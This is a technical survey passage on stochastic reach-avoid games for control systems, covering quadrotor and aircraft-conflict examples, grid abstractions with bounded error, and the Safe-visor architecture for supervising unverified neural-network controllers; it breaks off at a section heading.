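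Requiring continuity for every Borel set can rule out even simple systems without noise. If the boat from the earlier example has no noise, its next state is exactly x + u + w. Suppose Q contains only the point 0. The probability of landing in Q is then 1 if x + u + w = 0 and 0 otherwise, however close the sum is to 0, so the assumption fails. With Gaussian noise the assumption holds, because the distribution has a density that changes smoothly with the inputs. Ding and colleagues give this as one sufficient condition, and finitely many inputs for both players as another.

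The theorem does not require continuity in the state, but a program that stores one number for each small cell of the state space assumes that the value changes little within a cell. If the dynamics jump inside a cell, the theorem still guarantees that an exact value exists at every point, but it gives no bound on the error of the stored number.

### The pure safety version

Many applications have no target, only a set to stay in. Ding and colleagues obtain this case by computing the risk instead of the chance of success. The system is safe for the whole horizon if it never reaches the unsafe set, so the unsafe set becomes the target, which the adversary wants to reach and the controller wants to miss. The operator becomes

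(B′J)(x) = 1_unsafe(x) + 1_S(x) · inf over u of [ sup over w of E[J(next state)] ].

The controller now minimises and the adversary maximises, but the controller still moves first. Applying B′ a total of H times to the function that is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere gives the smallest violation probability the controller can guarantee. An eta is achievable if this probability is at most eta for every starting state in X0.

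Subtracting the risk J from 1 gives the probability of staying safe, V = 1 - J. The minus sign swaps inf and sup, and for a safe state the formula becomes the earlier max-min recursion for V_n.

*Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) describes another method for systems without an adversary. The designer takes the safe set as the target and its complement as the set to avoid, and requires the system to be in the target at the final time. Fixing the time of arrival also helps with the quadrotor.

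### The quadrotor game

The test system of Kamgarpour and colleagues is a quadrotor at Stanford University. From trials on the real machine they knew that its horizontal motion is close to a double integrator, in which the controller sets the acceleration, acceleration adds up to velocity, and velocity adds up to position. The game describes the quadrotor's position p and velocity v relative to the ground vehicle. Along one axis,

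p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.1 v(k) + 0.005 (g sin φ(k) + w(k)) + noise,

v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.1 (g sin φ(k) + w(k)) + noise,

where φ is the tilt command, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and a step lasts 0.1 seconds. The second horizontal axis has the same form.

| Element | Value on each axis |
|---|---|
| Target set K | within 0.2 m and 0.2 m/s of the vehicle |
| Safe set S | within 1.2 m and 1 m/s of the vehicle |
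| Tilt commands | -10° to 10° in steps of 2.5° |
| Vehicle's acceleration w | -0.4 to 0.4 m/s², computed in steps of 0.1 |
| Noise | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.04 m and 0.04 m/s per step |
| Horizon H | 10 steps, or one second |
| Grid | 61 × 41 nodes |

A tilt of 10° accelerates the quadrotor at about 1.7 m/s², so it is much more agile than the vehicle. Its smallest non-zero tilt, 2.5°, gives 0.43 m/s², just enough to match the vehicle's hardest acceleration. If the vehicle works against the quadrotor both while the quadrotor speeds up and while it brakes, about 1.3 m/s² of relative acceleration remains. By a rough calculation that ignores noise, a quadrotor starting at rest can then reach the hover region in one second from about 0.6 m away. From further away the computed probability must be low, even though the safe set extends to 1.2 m.

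The result is a contour map of the max-min probability over position and velocity. Kamgarpour and colleagues explain that if the quadrotor starts inside the 0.8 contour and follows the max-min policy, it safely reaches the hover region within one second with probability at least 0.8, whatever the vehicle does within its limits. A draft of their paper compares this with an earlier method that treated all disturbances as worst-case. The earlier method needs a hard bound on the noise, which a Gaussian does not have.

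The figure of 0.8 was computed on a coarse grid, with nodes 0.04 m and 0.05 m/s apart, about as far as the noise moves the state in a single step. The theorem applies to the exact recursion, and the paper gives no bound on the error from using the grid. Kamgarpour and colleagues computed the map but report no flights with the resulting policy. The flight tests they mention used the earlier worst-case method.

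### What splitting the axes assumes

The full game has four state variables, a position and a velocity on each of two axes. Kamgarpour and colleagues solve each axis separately, so their grid has only two dimensions.

Treating the two axes separately works well for staying safe. If the policy on one axis guarantees safety with probability p, the policy on the other guarantees it with probability q, and the noise on the two axes is independent, then together they guarantee at least pq. This holds because, whatever the vehicle's accelerations in a step, the average of the product of the two values equals the product of their averages, and neither average falls below its present value. Two guarantees of 0.8 therefore give 0.64. If the noise is correlated, the failure probabilities at worst add up, which leaves a guarantee of 0.6.

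The argument fails for the hover region. To hover above the vehicle, the quadrotor must be in the target on both axes at the same step. The separate calculations count each axis as a success once it reaches its target, even if the other axis reaches its target at a different step. If one axis is in its target only at step 3 and the other only at step 7, each calculation gives a success probability of 1, but the quadrotor never hovers above the vehicle.

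This matters because the noise can push an axis back out of its target. An axis that has just crossed the edge of the target, moving inwards at the permitted 0.2 m/s, travels 0.02 m in the next step, while the noise in position has a standard deviation of 0.04 m. The probability that it is outside again after that step is about 0.3. The recursion does not count this as a failure, and the condition that defines the policy does not cover states in the target, so nothing requires the policy to keep the first axis there until the second reaches its own target. The 0.8 contour therefore applies to one axis only, and starting both axes inside it does not imply a probability of 0.64 that the quadrotor reaches the real target.

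Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, found the same difficulty in systems without noise. They compute the set of states from which each smaller subsystem can reach a target, then combine these sets to get the result for the whole system. For reaching the target at a fixed time, they prove conditions under which combining the sets adds no error. The set of states from which the whole system can reach the target at some time within the horizon often cannot be rebuilt this way.

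Fixing the time also makes the quadrotor's guarantee valid. If both axes must be in the target at step 10 and safe until then, the payoff on each axis is a single product, and the argument for pq holds again. The probabilities would be lower than in the published map, because an axis that arrives early has to stay or return. The alternative is to solve the game in all four dimensions.

### Two aircraft

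The journal paper applies the pure safety version to air traffic. The controller flies one aircraft, and the game treats the unknown pilot of the other as hostile. The three state variables are the other aircraft's two horizontal coordinates and its heading, all relative to the first aircraft. Both fly at 6 nautical miles per minute, with turns at 1 degree per second, and the horizon is 2.5 minutes, or ten 15-second steps. A violation occurs if the aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other.

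The noise comes mainly from wind, and Ding and colleagues let it depend on the state. Two aircraft that are close together fly through nearly the same wind, which hardly changes their relative position. When they are further apart, the winds differ more and the noise is larger. The kernel satisfies the continuity assumption automatically, since each pilot has only three choices.

Ding and colleagues computed the worst-case conflict probability on a grid of 121 × 81 × 73 nodes, covering 30 by 20 nautical miles and all relative headings. They plotted the set of starting positions from which this probability is at least 1%. From positions outside this set, the first aircraft avoids a conflict with probability at least 99% (an eta of 0.01). Under the policy, the pilot flies straight while the other aircraft is far away and starts an evasive turn as it approaches the edge of the set.

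The noise model treats disturbances as independent from step to step, so the guarantee does not cover those that are not, such as a wind forecast that is wrong in the same direction for the whole 2.5 minutes. For busier airspace, Ding and colleagues propose looking up the conflict probability for each pair of aircraft separately and giving priority to the pairs where it is highest. This helps a controller on the ground decide which aircraft to redirect first, but it gives no guarantee for three aircraft together, because a turn that avoids one may lead towards another.

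Neither example has a learned controller. In both, the recursion produces the policy as a table. If an engineer used the same game to check a trained network, only the adversary would optimise. For one axis of the quadrotor, this would leave 9 input combinations per node instead of 81. The number of nodes, which makes these calculations computationally intensive, would stay the same.

### The cost of a grid

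At every step, the computer tries each combination of inputs at each node. Each added state variable multiplies the number of nodes, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the dimension. In the table below, the rows for two axes and three aircraft describe calculations that were not run in these papers but use the published spacing and input choices.

| Game | State variables | Nodes | Input combinations | Averages per step |
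|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, one axis | 2 | 2,501 | 81 | 200,000 |
| Two aircraft | 3 | 715,473 | 9 | 6.4 million |
| Quadrotor, both axes | 4 | 6.3 million | 6,561 | 41 billion |
| Three aircraft | 6 | 510 billion | 27 | 14 trillion |

A computer evaluating a million averages per second takes a fifth of a second per step for one axis of the quadrotor and more than eleven hours for both. The actual gap is wider because each average for both axes also covers more possible next states. Ding and colleagues put the practical limit of such grids at about four continuous state variables.

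More complex requirements use up this allowance quickly. Abate and colleagues suggest limiting how often the heating system switches by adding a counter to the state, but they point out that this adds a dimension. Greater accuracy also requires more grid nodes. For systems without an adversary, Kamgarpour and colleagues cite a result that the error shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing, so halving the error takes 4 times as many nodes in two dimensions and 16 times as many in four.

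Decomposition can raise the limit for systems with the right structure. Chen and colleagues used it to analyse a quadrotor model with ten state variables. However, the model had no noise, and the results were somewhat conservative when it included an adversarial disturbance. Ding and colleagues suggest using a fine grid only where the value changes quickly, or replacing the table with a formula that has a few adjustable parameters. They leave open whether the values on a grid converge to the true max-min probability as the grid becomes finer.

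## Replacing a continuous game by a finite one with a bounded error

A grid lets a computer run the backward recursion, but Kamgarpour and colleagues gave no bound on the error that their grid introduced. Zhong and colleagues also divide the state space into cells, but they prove a limit on how much the continuous game can differ from the game on the cells, and they lower the guarantee to account for this difference. This gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe in the continuous game, which remains valid even when coarse cells make it lower.

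### Cutting the game into cells

Finitely many bounded cells cannot cover an unbounded space, so the designer chooses a bounded region of interest and divides only that region into cells. Each cell gets one representative point, such as its centre. Everything outside the region becomes one extra state, which the game can enter but never leave. The designer divides the input sets U and W in the same way and keeps one representative input per cell.

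The result is a finite abstraction, a game with finitely many states and inputs that stands in for the continuous one. A hat marks its states and inputs, as in x̂, û and ŵ. Its transition probabilities come from the original kernel. The probability of moving from x̂ to a given cell is the probability that the continuous system, starting exactly at x̂ with inputs û and ŵ, lands in that cell at the next step.

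For the boat in its channel, cells of width 0.1 give 20 states, with centres at -0.95, -0.85 and so on up to 0.95. Cells of the same width reduce the current to the four values -0.15, -0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. An abstract boat at 0.65 in a current of 0.15 then represents a real boat at 0.63 in a current of 0.2. A computer can solve the abstract game exactly, but the solution is useful only if the two boats stay close together.

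### Three conditions

The proof that they do is an (ε, δ)-approximate probabilistic relation. It starts from a set of pairs (x, x̂) that we count as close enough and call related. For the boat, these are all pairs in which x and x̂ are at most 0.1 apart. A second set contains the pairs (w, ŵ) of adversary inputs that count as close enough. The definition has three conditions.

1. If x and x̂ are related, their outputs differ by at most ε.
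2. From related states, the control player can imitate every abstract input, and whatever the adversary then does, the next two states are again related with probability at least 1 - δ.
3. Every starting state of the continuous game is related to some starting state of the abstraction.

ε is a distance the designer has to allow for at every moment, and δ is the probability, in each step, that the two games move further apart than the relation allows.

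The second condition contains four quantifiers, and their order matters:

for every û there is a u such that for every w there is a ŵ such that the next states are related with probability at least 1 - δ.

Read from left to right, this is the order of moves in the controller-first game. The solution of the abstract game supplies û. The real controller must turn û into a real input u before the adversary moves, so u may depend on x, x̂ and û but not on w. The adversary then picks w knowing u. The matching ŵ that the proof requires comes last, so it may depend on everything before it.

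If "for every w" came before "there is a u", the controller could choose u based on the adversary's move w, and the proof would cover only a controller that moves second. An earlier definition by Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani let u depend on w. Zhong and colleagues removed that dependence because the controller moves first in their game.

The condition also treats the two players differently. The real controller must be able to imitate every abstract input û, so the abstract game includes no control move that is unavailable in the real one. The abstract adversary must be able to imitate every move of the real adversary, so the abstract game includes all of the adversary's real options. The abstract control player may therefore have fewer options than the real one, and the abstract adversary may have more, both of which can only lower the guarantee.

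### One noise for both games

The second condition involves the probability that two random states are related, which depends on how the noise in the two games is drawn. If the noise for the two boats were drawn independently, the difference between their next positions would have a standard deviation of about 0.57 even if both boats aimed at the same point, and they would end up within 0.1 of each other only 14% of the time. That would make δ 0.86, which is too large for any guarantee to be useful.

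If both games use the same random draw, the noise pushes the two boats by the same amount and cancels from the difference. Such a joint construction is called a coupling. The definition requires a joint probability distribution over pairs of next states in which the real state on its own follows the kernel T, the abstract state on its own follows the kernel of the abstraction, and the pair is related with probability at least 1 - δ. The coupling doesn't change the probabilities within either game, so the designer may choose whichever coupling gives the smallest δ.

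The controller has to keep track of the abstract state x̂ while the real system runs, because the control input depends on both the real state and x̂.

### Turning an abstract input into a real one

The rule that computes u from x, x̂ and û is the interface function. For the boat we can use

u = û - (x - x̂).

The boat follows the abstract input and also corrects its distance from the abstract boat. Apart from the current, both boats then head for x̂ + û. The current differs from its representative by at most 0.05, and rounding the abstract boat to the centre of a cell adds at most another 0.05. The two boats are therefore never more than 0.1 apart after the step, whatever the noise, so the relation holds with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.

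The correction uses up to 0.1 of the control input, and u may not exceed 1, so the abstract boat may use only inputs up to 0.9.

In most systems one step is too short to remove the whole mismatch. Suppose a step shrinks the existing mismatch to a fraction r of its size, while rounding and the other approximations add at most γ. A mismatch of ε then becomes at most rε + γ, and this is no larger than ε provided that

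ε ≥ γ / (1 - r).

Zhong and colleagues use a condition of this form and measure the mismatch in a weighted distance, which their algorithm chooses together with the correction. They add up five contributions to γ: one from rounding the state, one from the difference between w and ŵ, and three from using a simplified model.

Their quadrotor model shows how much a slow correction costs. On one axis, the cells are 0.02 m by 0.02 m/s, and the interface function is

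u = û - 0.43 (x₁ - x̂₁) - 0.28 (x₂ - x̂₂),

where x₁ is the relative position and x₂ the relative velocity. From the matrices they publish, one can work out that γ is about 0.0197 and that a step removes only about 6.8% of the existing mismatch. The quotient is 0.29, which agrees with the ε of 0.2911 that they report. Cells two centimetres wide thus lead to a possible error of 29 centimetres.

A stronger correction would reduce ε but require more control input. The command u ranges from -0.25 to 0.25, and Zhong and colleagues let the abstract game use only values between -0.12 and 0.12. The remaining 0.13 is just enough for the largest correction that can arise while the two states are related.

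### A safety requirement as an automaton

Some requirements depend on what happened earlier. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the output must stay in [-2, 2] for 20 steps if it starts in [0, 2], but in [-1.8, 1.8] if it starts in [-1.8, 0). An output of 1.9 is safe in a run that starts in [0, 2] but violates the requirement in a run that starts in [-1.8, 0), so no fixed set of safe outputs can express the requirement.

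A deterministic finite automaton can check this rule with a few states. A labelling function first replaces each output with one of finitely many labels, here five, one for each interval between the numbers in the rule and one for everything beyond ±2. The automaton starts in a state q0. The first label sends it to one state if the wide band applies and to another if the narrow band applies. It stays there while the labels are permitted. A forbidden label sends it to the accepting state, which it never leaves, and the run counts as a violation.

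The designer adds the automaton's state q to the game's state x, so the game is now played on pairs (x, q). Staying safe in this larger game means avoiding a fixed set of states, as in the earlier sections. The table is longer because it needs one copy of the grid for every state of the automaton.

The error ε makes some labels uncertain. If the abstract output is 1.75 and ε is 0.15, the real output may lie on either side of 1.8. Among all the labels that the real output could have, the recursion uses the one with the worst consequences for the controller. In effect, this narrows each safe band by ε on each side.

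### The recursion with δ

Let J_n(x̂, q) be a bound on the probability of a violation within the next n steps. J_0 is 1 if q is the accepting state and 0 otherwise. For every other q,

J_(n+1)(x̂, q) = min over û of [ max over ŵ of ( (1 - δ) · E[J_n(x̂′, q′)] + δ ) ].

Here x̂′ is the next abstract state, and q′ is the worst automaton state that any output within ε of the abstract output could produce. In the finite game, the average E is a sum over cells. Apart from q′ and δ, the formula is the exact recursion for the violation probability.

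The recursion contains δ twice, once for each possible outcome of a step. With probability at least 1 - δ, the states stay related, and J_n describes what follows. Otherwise, the abstraction no longer gives information about the real system, and the recursion immediately counts a violation, even though the real system may be safe.

We can prove by induction that J bounds the real risk. Suppose J_n is a valid bound for every related pair with n steps to go. With n+1 steps to go, the controller takes the best û from its table and applies the interface function. Whatever w the real adversary picks, the abstraction contains a matching ŵ, which the maximum over ŵ covers. If the next states are related, J_n bounds the remaining risk by assumption. If they are not, the bound already includes the full risk.

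For the boat, δ is zero, so only ε lowers the guarantee. With ε = 0.1, the abstract boat must stay within 0.9 of the middle. Under the best abstract input, û = -x̂, and the worst current, 0.15, each step is safe with probability 0.965. From any start within 0.9 of the middle, the guarantee for ten steps is about 0.70, compared with a true max-min safety probability of 0.78. Cells of width 0.02 reduce ε to 0.02 and raise the guarantee to 0.77.

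### What a small δ costs over many steps

A per-step slip probability looks harmless until it accumulates. Suppose the abstract system never violates the requirement by itself. The recursion then gives

J_H = 1 - (1 - δ)^H.

With δ = 0.001 and H = 600, this is 1 - 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.45, from possible slips alone, before counting any harm from noise or the adversary. To meet an eta of 0.01 over 600 steps, δ would have to stay below 1.7 in 100,000, the limit calculated earlier for all risks together.

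A designer can make δ smaller by accepting a larger ε. When noise affects the two games differently, the mismatch grows with the size of the noise, and the relation must hold for every noise value except those in the far tails. A Gaussian variable falls more than 3.3 standard deviations from its mean with probability 0.001, and more than 4.3 with probability 0.000017. Making δ sixty times smaller therefore increases the noise's contribution to the mismatch by only about 30%. If the abstraction only rounds the original state and the same noise is added to both games, the noise contributes nothing to the mismatch and δ can be zero.

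The factor (1 - δ) requires an extra assumption. The definition limits the probability of a slip on average over the next abstract states, but Zhong and colleagues assume that the limit holds for each next abstract state separately. They argue that this adds no difficulty in practice because existing ways of building the relation already enforce it. The definition alone, however, could allow slips to be concentrated on the few abstract states that only extreme noise reaches. Without the assumption, a simple argument still gives a valid bound, which omits the factor (1 - δ) and adds δ at every step. Over 600 steps at δ = 0.001, slips would then contribute 60% to the error bound instead of 45%.

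For a task such as reaching a target, the automaton instead accepts when the system succeeds, and the controller maximises the probability of success. Each step until the system reaches the target multiplies this probability by (1 - δ), so a controller that gets there quickly reduces it by less than the full horizon would suggest.

Zhong and colleagues prove that, without an adversary, this recursion gives a bound at least as good as an earlier one by Haesaert and Soudjani. They compare the two on a linear system with three states, whose output has to reach [-0.3, 0.3] within 90 steps without leaving [-2, 2]. Both calculations use ε = 0.2466 and δ = 0.1, and the new recursion gives the higher guarantee for starting outputs between 0.5 and 1.5. With a δ that large, even the new recursion loses a tenth of the probability at every step before the output reaches the target interval.

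### A nonlinear system with three states

To build the relation automatically, Zhong and colleagues restrict the dynamics to

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E φ(F x(k)) + D w(k) + R ς(k).

This is a linear system with one added nonlinear term φ, whose slope must lie between two known numbers. Models of some robots and magnetic bearings have this form. In the running example, φ is the sine function, whose slope lies between -1 and 1. The state has three components, the controller has three inputs, each between -2.5 and 2.5, and the adversary has one input between -0.5 and 0.5. The requirement is the rule about the wide and narrow bands.

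They first replace the three-dimensional state with a single number x̂, linked to it by a matrix P so that P x̂ approximates x. The interface function becomes

u = (K + bL)(x - P x̂) + Q x̂ + R̃ û + G φ(F P x̂).

The first term corrects the mismatch, where b is the slope of φ between the two states. The terms with Q and G compensate for dynamics that the one-dimensional model does not reproduce, and R̃ converts the abstract input into three real ones. An algorithm tries values of ε and the shrinking factor. For each combination, it solves a convex optimisation problem to find the matrices of the correction and the weighted distance, then checks whether the mismatch stays within ε.

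The search can succeed only if a linear controller could stabilise the system with the nonlinear term held at its lowest slope, at its highest slope and at zero. Zhong and colleagues leave a systematic construction for general nonlinear systems to future work.

The reduction to one dimension makes the example computable. The abstraction has 101 states, 50 control inputs and 10 adversary inputs, and its transition table fills about 19 MB. An equally fine grid over all three dimensions would have a million states and 125,000 control inputs, and its table would take 4.65 billion GB.

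For the reduced model, the algorithm finds a relation with ε = 0.1509 and δ = 0.001. Zhong and colleagues report that the controller meets the requirement with probability at least 99.90% over the 20 steps. This is inconsistent with their own recursion, which would allow a guarantee of 99.90% for a single step. Over 20 steps, slips alone reduce the guarantee by 1 - 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, to at most 98.0%. They do not explain the difference.

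### The quadrotor with a provable error

The quadrotor study avoids this problem because its abstraction keeps both state variables. The same noise enters both games and cancels, so δ is zero even over a full minute of flight. Each guarantee in the table applies to one starting state.

| Requirement on the relative position | Steps | Abstract states | Transition table | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
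| Stay within 0.7 m for 60 seconds | 1,200 | 3,501 | 7.1 GB | 99.26% |
| Get within 0.5 m in 5 seconds | 100 | 7,501 | 32.7 GB | 94.77% |
| Get within 0.45 m and hold, never beyond 0.8 m, in 2 seconds | 40 | 4,401 | 11.3 GB | 98.75% |

The first guarantee corresponds to an eta of 0.0074. The error of 0.29 m greatly affects all three guarantees, because the abstract quadrotor has to meet tighter bounds than the real one. Proving that the real quadrotor stays within 0.7 m requires the abstract one to stay within 0.41 m, and proving that the real one has come within 0.45 m requires the abstract one to come within 0.16 m.

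The third requirement also contains a shortcut. The quadrotor normally has to hold its position for three time steps, but one is enough if it comes within 0.1 m of the vehicle. Since 0.1 m is less than ε, the abstract position is never precise enough to show that the real quadrotor is that close. The recursion always has to allow for the possibility that it isn't, so the proof can't use the shortcut, even though it may help the real quadrotor.

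Zhong and colleagues compare these results with what a conventional grid could prove. An older theory, which they apply to the methods of Kamgarpour and Ding, bounds the difference between the probability p on the continuous system and the probability p̂ on the grid:

|p - p̂| ≤ e,

where e shrinks in proportion to the size of the cells. A bound of 1 or more carries no information, because two probabilities never differ by more than 1.

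| Requirement | e with cells of 0.02 | Position spacing for a reasonable e | Transition table at that spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 0.7 m | 35,860 | 0.49 micrometres | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ GB |
| Get within 0.5 m | 4,356 | 4.1 micrometres | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ GB |
| Get within 0.45 m and hold | 1,345 | 12.9 micrometres | 6.8 × 10¹³ GB |

If e falls in proportion to the spacing, the spacings in the third column reduce it only to about 1, where it just starts to be informative. The figures also omit the error from discretizing the input sets, and including it would increase e.

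The older method still produces good controllers. Zhong and colleagues used it to compute controllers for the first two requirements and simulated each one 100,000 times. Every run met its requirement, as with the new controllers. The results differ only in the guarantees each method provides. *Controller Synthesis for Nonlinear Stochastic Games via Approximate Probabilistic Relations* (2022), a conference summary of the new method, attributes this difference to the dependence between the two games, which the older grid framework does not use when it computes the controller. A bound that compares the two sets of transition probabilities does not account for how closely two systems with the same noise can follow each other.

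Grid size remains the obstacle. The nonlinear example's abstraction has one dimension and the quadrotor's has two, and a table for the two-dimensional grid already takes up to 33 GB. Reducing the model helps only if the smaller model follows the original closely enough. Another option is to divide a large system into subsystems, build an abstraction of each, and combine them. Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani extended approximate probabilistic relations to networks of subsystems but, according to Zhong and colleagues, gave no algorithm for constructing the relation between a game and its abstraction.

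### Refining only the undecided cells

A uniform grid divides the state space as finely where safety is easy to decide as it does near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. *Temporal logic control for stochastic linear systems using abstraction refinement* (Svoreňová, Křetínský and colleagues, 2017) starts with a few large cells and splits only those that remain undecided. It studies linear systems with bounded noise and looks for the starting states from which a controller can meet a requirement, possibly over unlimited time, with probability 1.

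The abstraction is simpler when the specification only has to be satisfied with probability 1. An adversary who chose which attempts to send a message fail could block it forever. If each attempt instead fails at random half the time, the message eventually gets through with probability 1, and the same would be true if nine out of ten attempts failed. The abstraction therefore needs to record which cells the system can reach, but not how likely each one is. The answer is still correct if the designer has the wrong noise distribution, as long as the set of possible noise values is right. By contrast, the finite-horizon guarantee for the boat collapsed when the noise was larger than assumed.

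The abstraction records only which cell the system is in, and Player 2 chooses the exact point within that cell, which determines the cells the system can reach next under the noise. Player 2 does not represent an opponent in the world. Svoreňová and colleagues solve this game twice to sort the cells into three groups.

- If the controller can win whichever points Player 2 chooses, every state in the cell satisfies the requirement.
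- If the controller cannot win even when Player 2 helps it, no state in the cell does.
- If the controller can win only with help, the cell is undecided, and the algorithm splits it and solves the new game.

Further rounds can add cells to the first two groups but never remove them, so an engineer can stop after any round and use the controller for the cells already in the first group.

However, the algorithm may never finish. Svoreňová and colleagues construct an example in which the controller has to bring a point into a square with sides of length 1, and the noise moves the point by up to 0.5 in each direction. The range of the noise exactly fills the square, so the controller must aim precisely at the centre. Every starting point therefore needs its own input, and a finite set of cells cannot supply infinitely many inputs. As a result, the abstraction never proves that the problem can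 be solved from every state, although a simple controller does solve it.

Computation time rises quickly in the case study by Svoreňová and colleagues, which has two state variables, position and velocity. In one version, the game grows from 13 states and 37 actions to 346 states and 4,828 actions in five rounds, and the listed times rise from 5 seconds to 65 minutes. The time needed to build the game can grow exponentially with the number of cells. For problems where the system only has to reach a target, they also give a much faster method that finds the winning states directly but yields no controller. They combine the two methods by dividing the states into layers, according to the smallest number of steps in which the system could reach the target, and computing a controller from each layer to those below it. This saved considerable time when the shape of the target suited the system's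 dynamics, but little otherwise.

### Parity games for unlimited time

Requirements such as "keep returning to the charging station and never leave the safe area" have no last step from which to start a recursion. *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues, 2021) treats such requirements for nonlinear systems by expressing each one as a parity condition. A parity condition assigns numbers to the states of an automaton and is met when the highest number that recurs forever is even.

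The method first looks for the winning region, the set of states from which a controller can meet the requirement with probability 1. It then computes the highest probability of reaching that region. A controller that reaches the winning region with probability 0.9 and follows the winning policy from there meets the requirement with probability at least 0.9.

Only the second stage needs numerical transition probabilities. In the first, the abstraction is a game with two players and chance. One player controls the system and the other chooses the exact state within a cell. In standard abstractions for systems without a probability model, the second player also chooses the disturbance. This makes that player too strong here, because it could repeat an unlucky disturbance forever. Majumdar and colleagues assign the disturbance to chance, so that every outcome with positive probability eventually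 occurs. The controller can then win more easily, but the game is harder to solve. They use a recent algorithm to limit the extra computation.

On a couple of benchmarks, their program used up to about 150 times less time and memory than an earlier tool. They caution that part of the difference may come from the programming languages, since their program is written in C++ and the earlier tool in Python. But their method also has a better theoretical bound on running time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial in the number of cells, while the bound for the earlier approach is exponential.

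The winning region can be empty even if some policy meets the requirement with positive probability, and the lower bound is then zero. For example, no controller keeps the boat in its channel forever under Gaussian noise, so a method that requires certainty finds no winning state.

The model of Majumdar and colleagues also has no adversary outside the abstraction. The system receives a control input and noise, and the second player represents only the uncertainty within a cell. Including the ground vehicle's driver would require the second player to choose w as well, after seeing u, which could shrink the winning region but not enlarge it.

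## Supervising a neural network that flies a quadrotor

The finite game gives the quadrotor a policy that is good only at avoiding violations. A designer who also wants smooth tracking or good camera footage may prefer to train a neural network, but the network would have no proof of safety. In the Safe-visor architecture, the network flies the quadrotor, and a supervisor checks each command before it reaches the motors. If a command is too risky, the quadrotor instead carries out one from the proven policy, which is called the safety advisor. The guarantee is meant to cover any controller that issues commands in U, even a hostile one.

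### From Simplex to Safe-visor

The idea of supervising an unverified controller predates the current interest in neural networks. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture (2001) pairs a high-performance, unverified controller with a simpler, verified one. The designer finds a region of states, usually an ellipse, that the system never leaves under the verified controller. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a kind of distance from the desired state that keeps decreasing while the verified controller is running. The unverified controller can run inside the region, and the verified one takes over before the system leaves it.

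The ellipse is usually much smaller than the set of states from which the system can still recover, so the verified controller takes over more often than it needs to. Later versions enlarge the region by computing which states the system can reach. In these versions, the backup controller keeps the system safe but no longer performs the original task.

Shields do a similar job for systems with finitely many states, correcting the output of an unverified component whenever it would break a safety rule. Other run-time filters use model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead and adjusts a learned controller's command instead of replacing it. Zhong and colleagues (2023) list these filters along with Simplex and methods based on reachable sets, and note that for systems with continuous states this work deals only with the requirement to stay inside a fixed set.

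Simplex has difficulty with Gaussian noise, which can push the system out of any bounded region. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2021) therefore replaces the region with a limit on the probability of a violation. This first version of Safe-visor, which they had presented at a conference in 2019, accounts for noise but not for an adversary.

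In one simulation, a room had to stay between 19 and 21 °C for six hours, with a tolerable violation probability, eta, of 1%. The unverified controller never turns the heater on, and without supervision it failed in all of a million runs. With supervision, 99.02% of the runs stayed in range, and the supervisor accepted 19% of the controller's commands. The safety advisor alone kept 99.18% in range, so including the unverified controller raised the failure rate from 0.82% to 0.98%, just under the tolerance. In a second simulation, with a traffic light, the advisor alone failed in 0.011% of the runs and the supervised system in 0.042%, against a tolerance of 0.05%. In effect, the supervisor lets the unverified controller add to the advisor's failure risk as long as the total stays within eta.

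This first version used an ordinary grid and left the grid's error out of the guarantee. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) added the approximate probabilistic relation and automata. Zhong and colleagues added the adversary in the 2022 preprint and presented the result at the AI conference AAAI in 2023.

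### The safety advisor

The advisor consists of the policy from the recursion with ε and δ and its interface function. The computer calculates the policy before the flight and stores it as a table, so during the flight the advisor only has to look up an abstract input and convert it with the interface function.

Zhong and colleagues design a separate advisor and supervisor for each of the quadrotor's horizontal axes, E and N. On the E axis, the quadrotor must stay within 0.5 m of the vehicle for one minute, or 600 steps. The N axis has the same limit, and whenever the quadrotor comes within 0.3 m, it must also be within 0.4 m one step later and within 0.45 m two steps later. Eta is 0.01 for each axis, so the two together allow a violation probability of up to 0.02.

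The abstraction has 2,001 states, made up of 50 × 40 cells of 0.02 m by 0.02 m/s and one state for everything outside them. It has 25 control inputs and 12 adversary inputs. The computation took about 1.2 hours for the E axis and 5.2 hours for the N axis. Most of the difference probably comes from the extra rule. The N-axis automaton has four states in which the requirement is still intact, compared with one for the E axis, so the N axis needs a table four times as long.

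As in the earlier quadrotor study, δ is zero. The position error ε is 0.067 m, far below the earlier 0.29 m, although the cells are the same size. The published values imply that each step removes about 22% of an existing mismatch, compared with 7% in the earlier study.

Both papers limit the advisor's abstract inputs to 0.12 m/s² in either direction, which is probably a misprint. The 25 inputs are 0.2 m/s² apart, so if each is at the centre of its cell, only zero lies within that limit, and an advisor that always chose zero could not hold a position for a minute. The correction in the interface function needs at most about 1.29 of the available 2.5 m/s². That leaves at least about 1.21, which suggests that the intended limit was 1.2.

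### Can the abstraction follow the command?

The numbers in the advisor's table describe the abstract quadrotor and apply to the real one only while the two states are related. The supervisor therefore starts with a relation test, which checks whether the states would still be related after the network's command.

Normally the abstract input comes first, and the interface function finds a real command to match it. With a network, the real command u comes first, and the supervisor searches for an abstract input û that makes the abstract quadrotor follow the real one, whatever the adversary does. If there is no such û, the supervisor rejects the command without checking the risk.

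For the quadrotor, this comes down to one inequality. The command passes if some û satisfies

‖A(x - x̂) + Bu - Bû‖ ≤ ε - γ,

where ‖·‖ is the weighted distance that defines the relation. The left side is the mismatch that the step would leave if there were no rounding and both adversary inputs were equal. Those two effects add at most γ = 0.015, so the right side is 0.052.

How strict the inequality is depends on the current mismatch between the two states. If they coincide, any command within about 1.76 m/s² of an available û passes. With abstract inputs up to 1.2 m/s², this includes every command the quadrotor can execute. If the mismatch is close to its limit, the command must also help reduce it, and one that acts to increase it can fail even in the middle of the safe region.

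### Past risk and future risk

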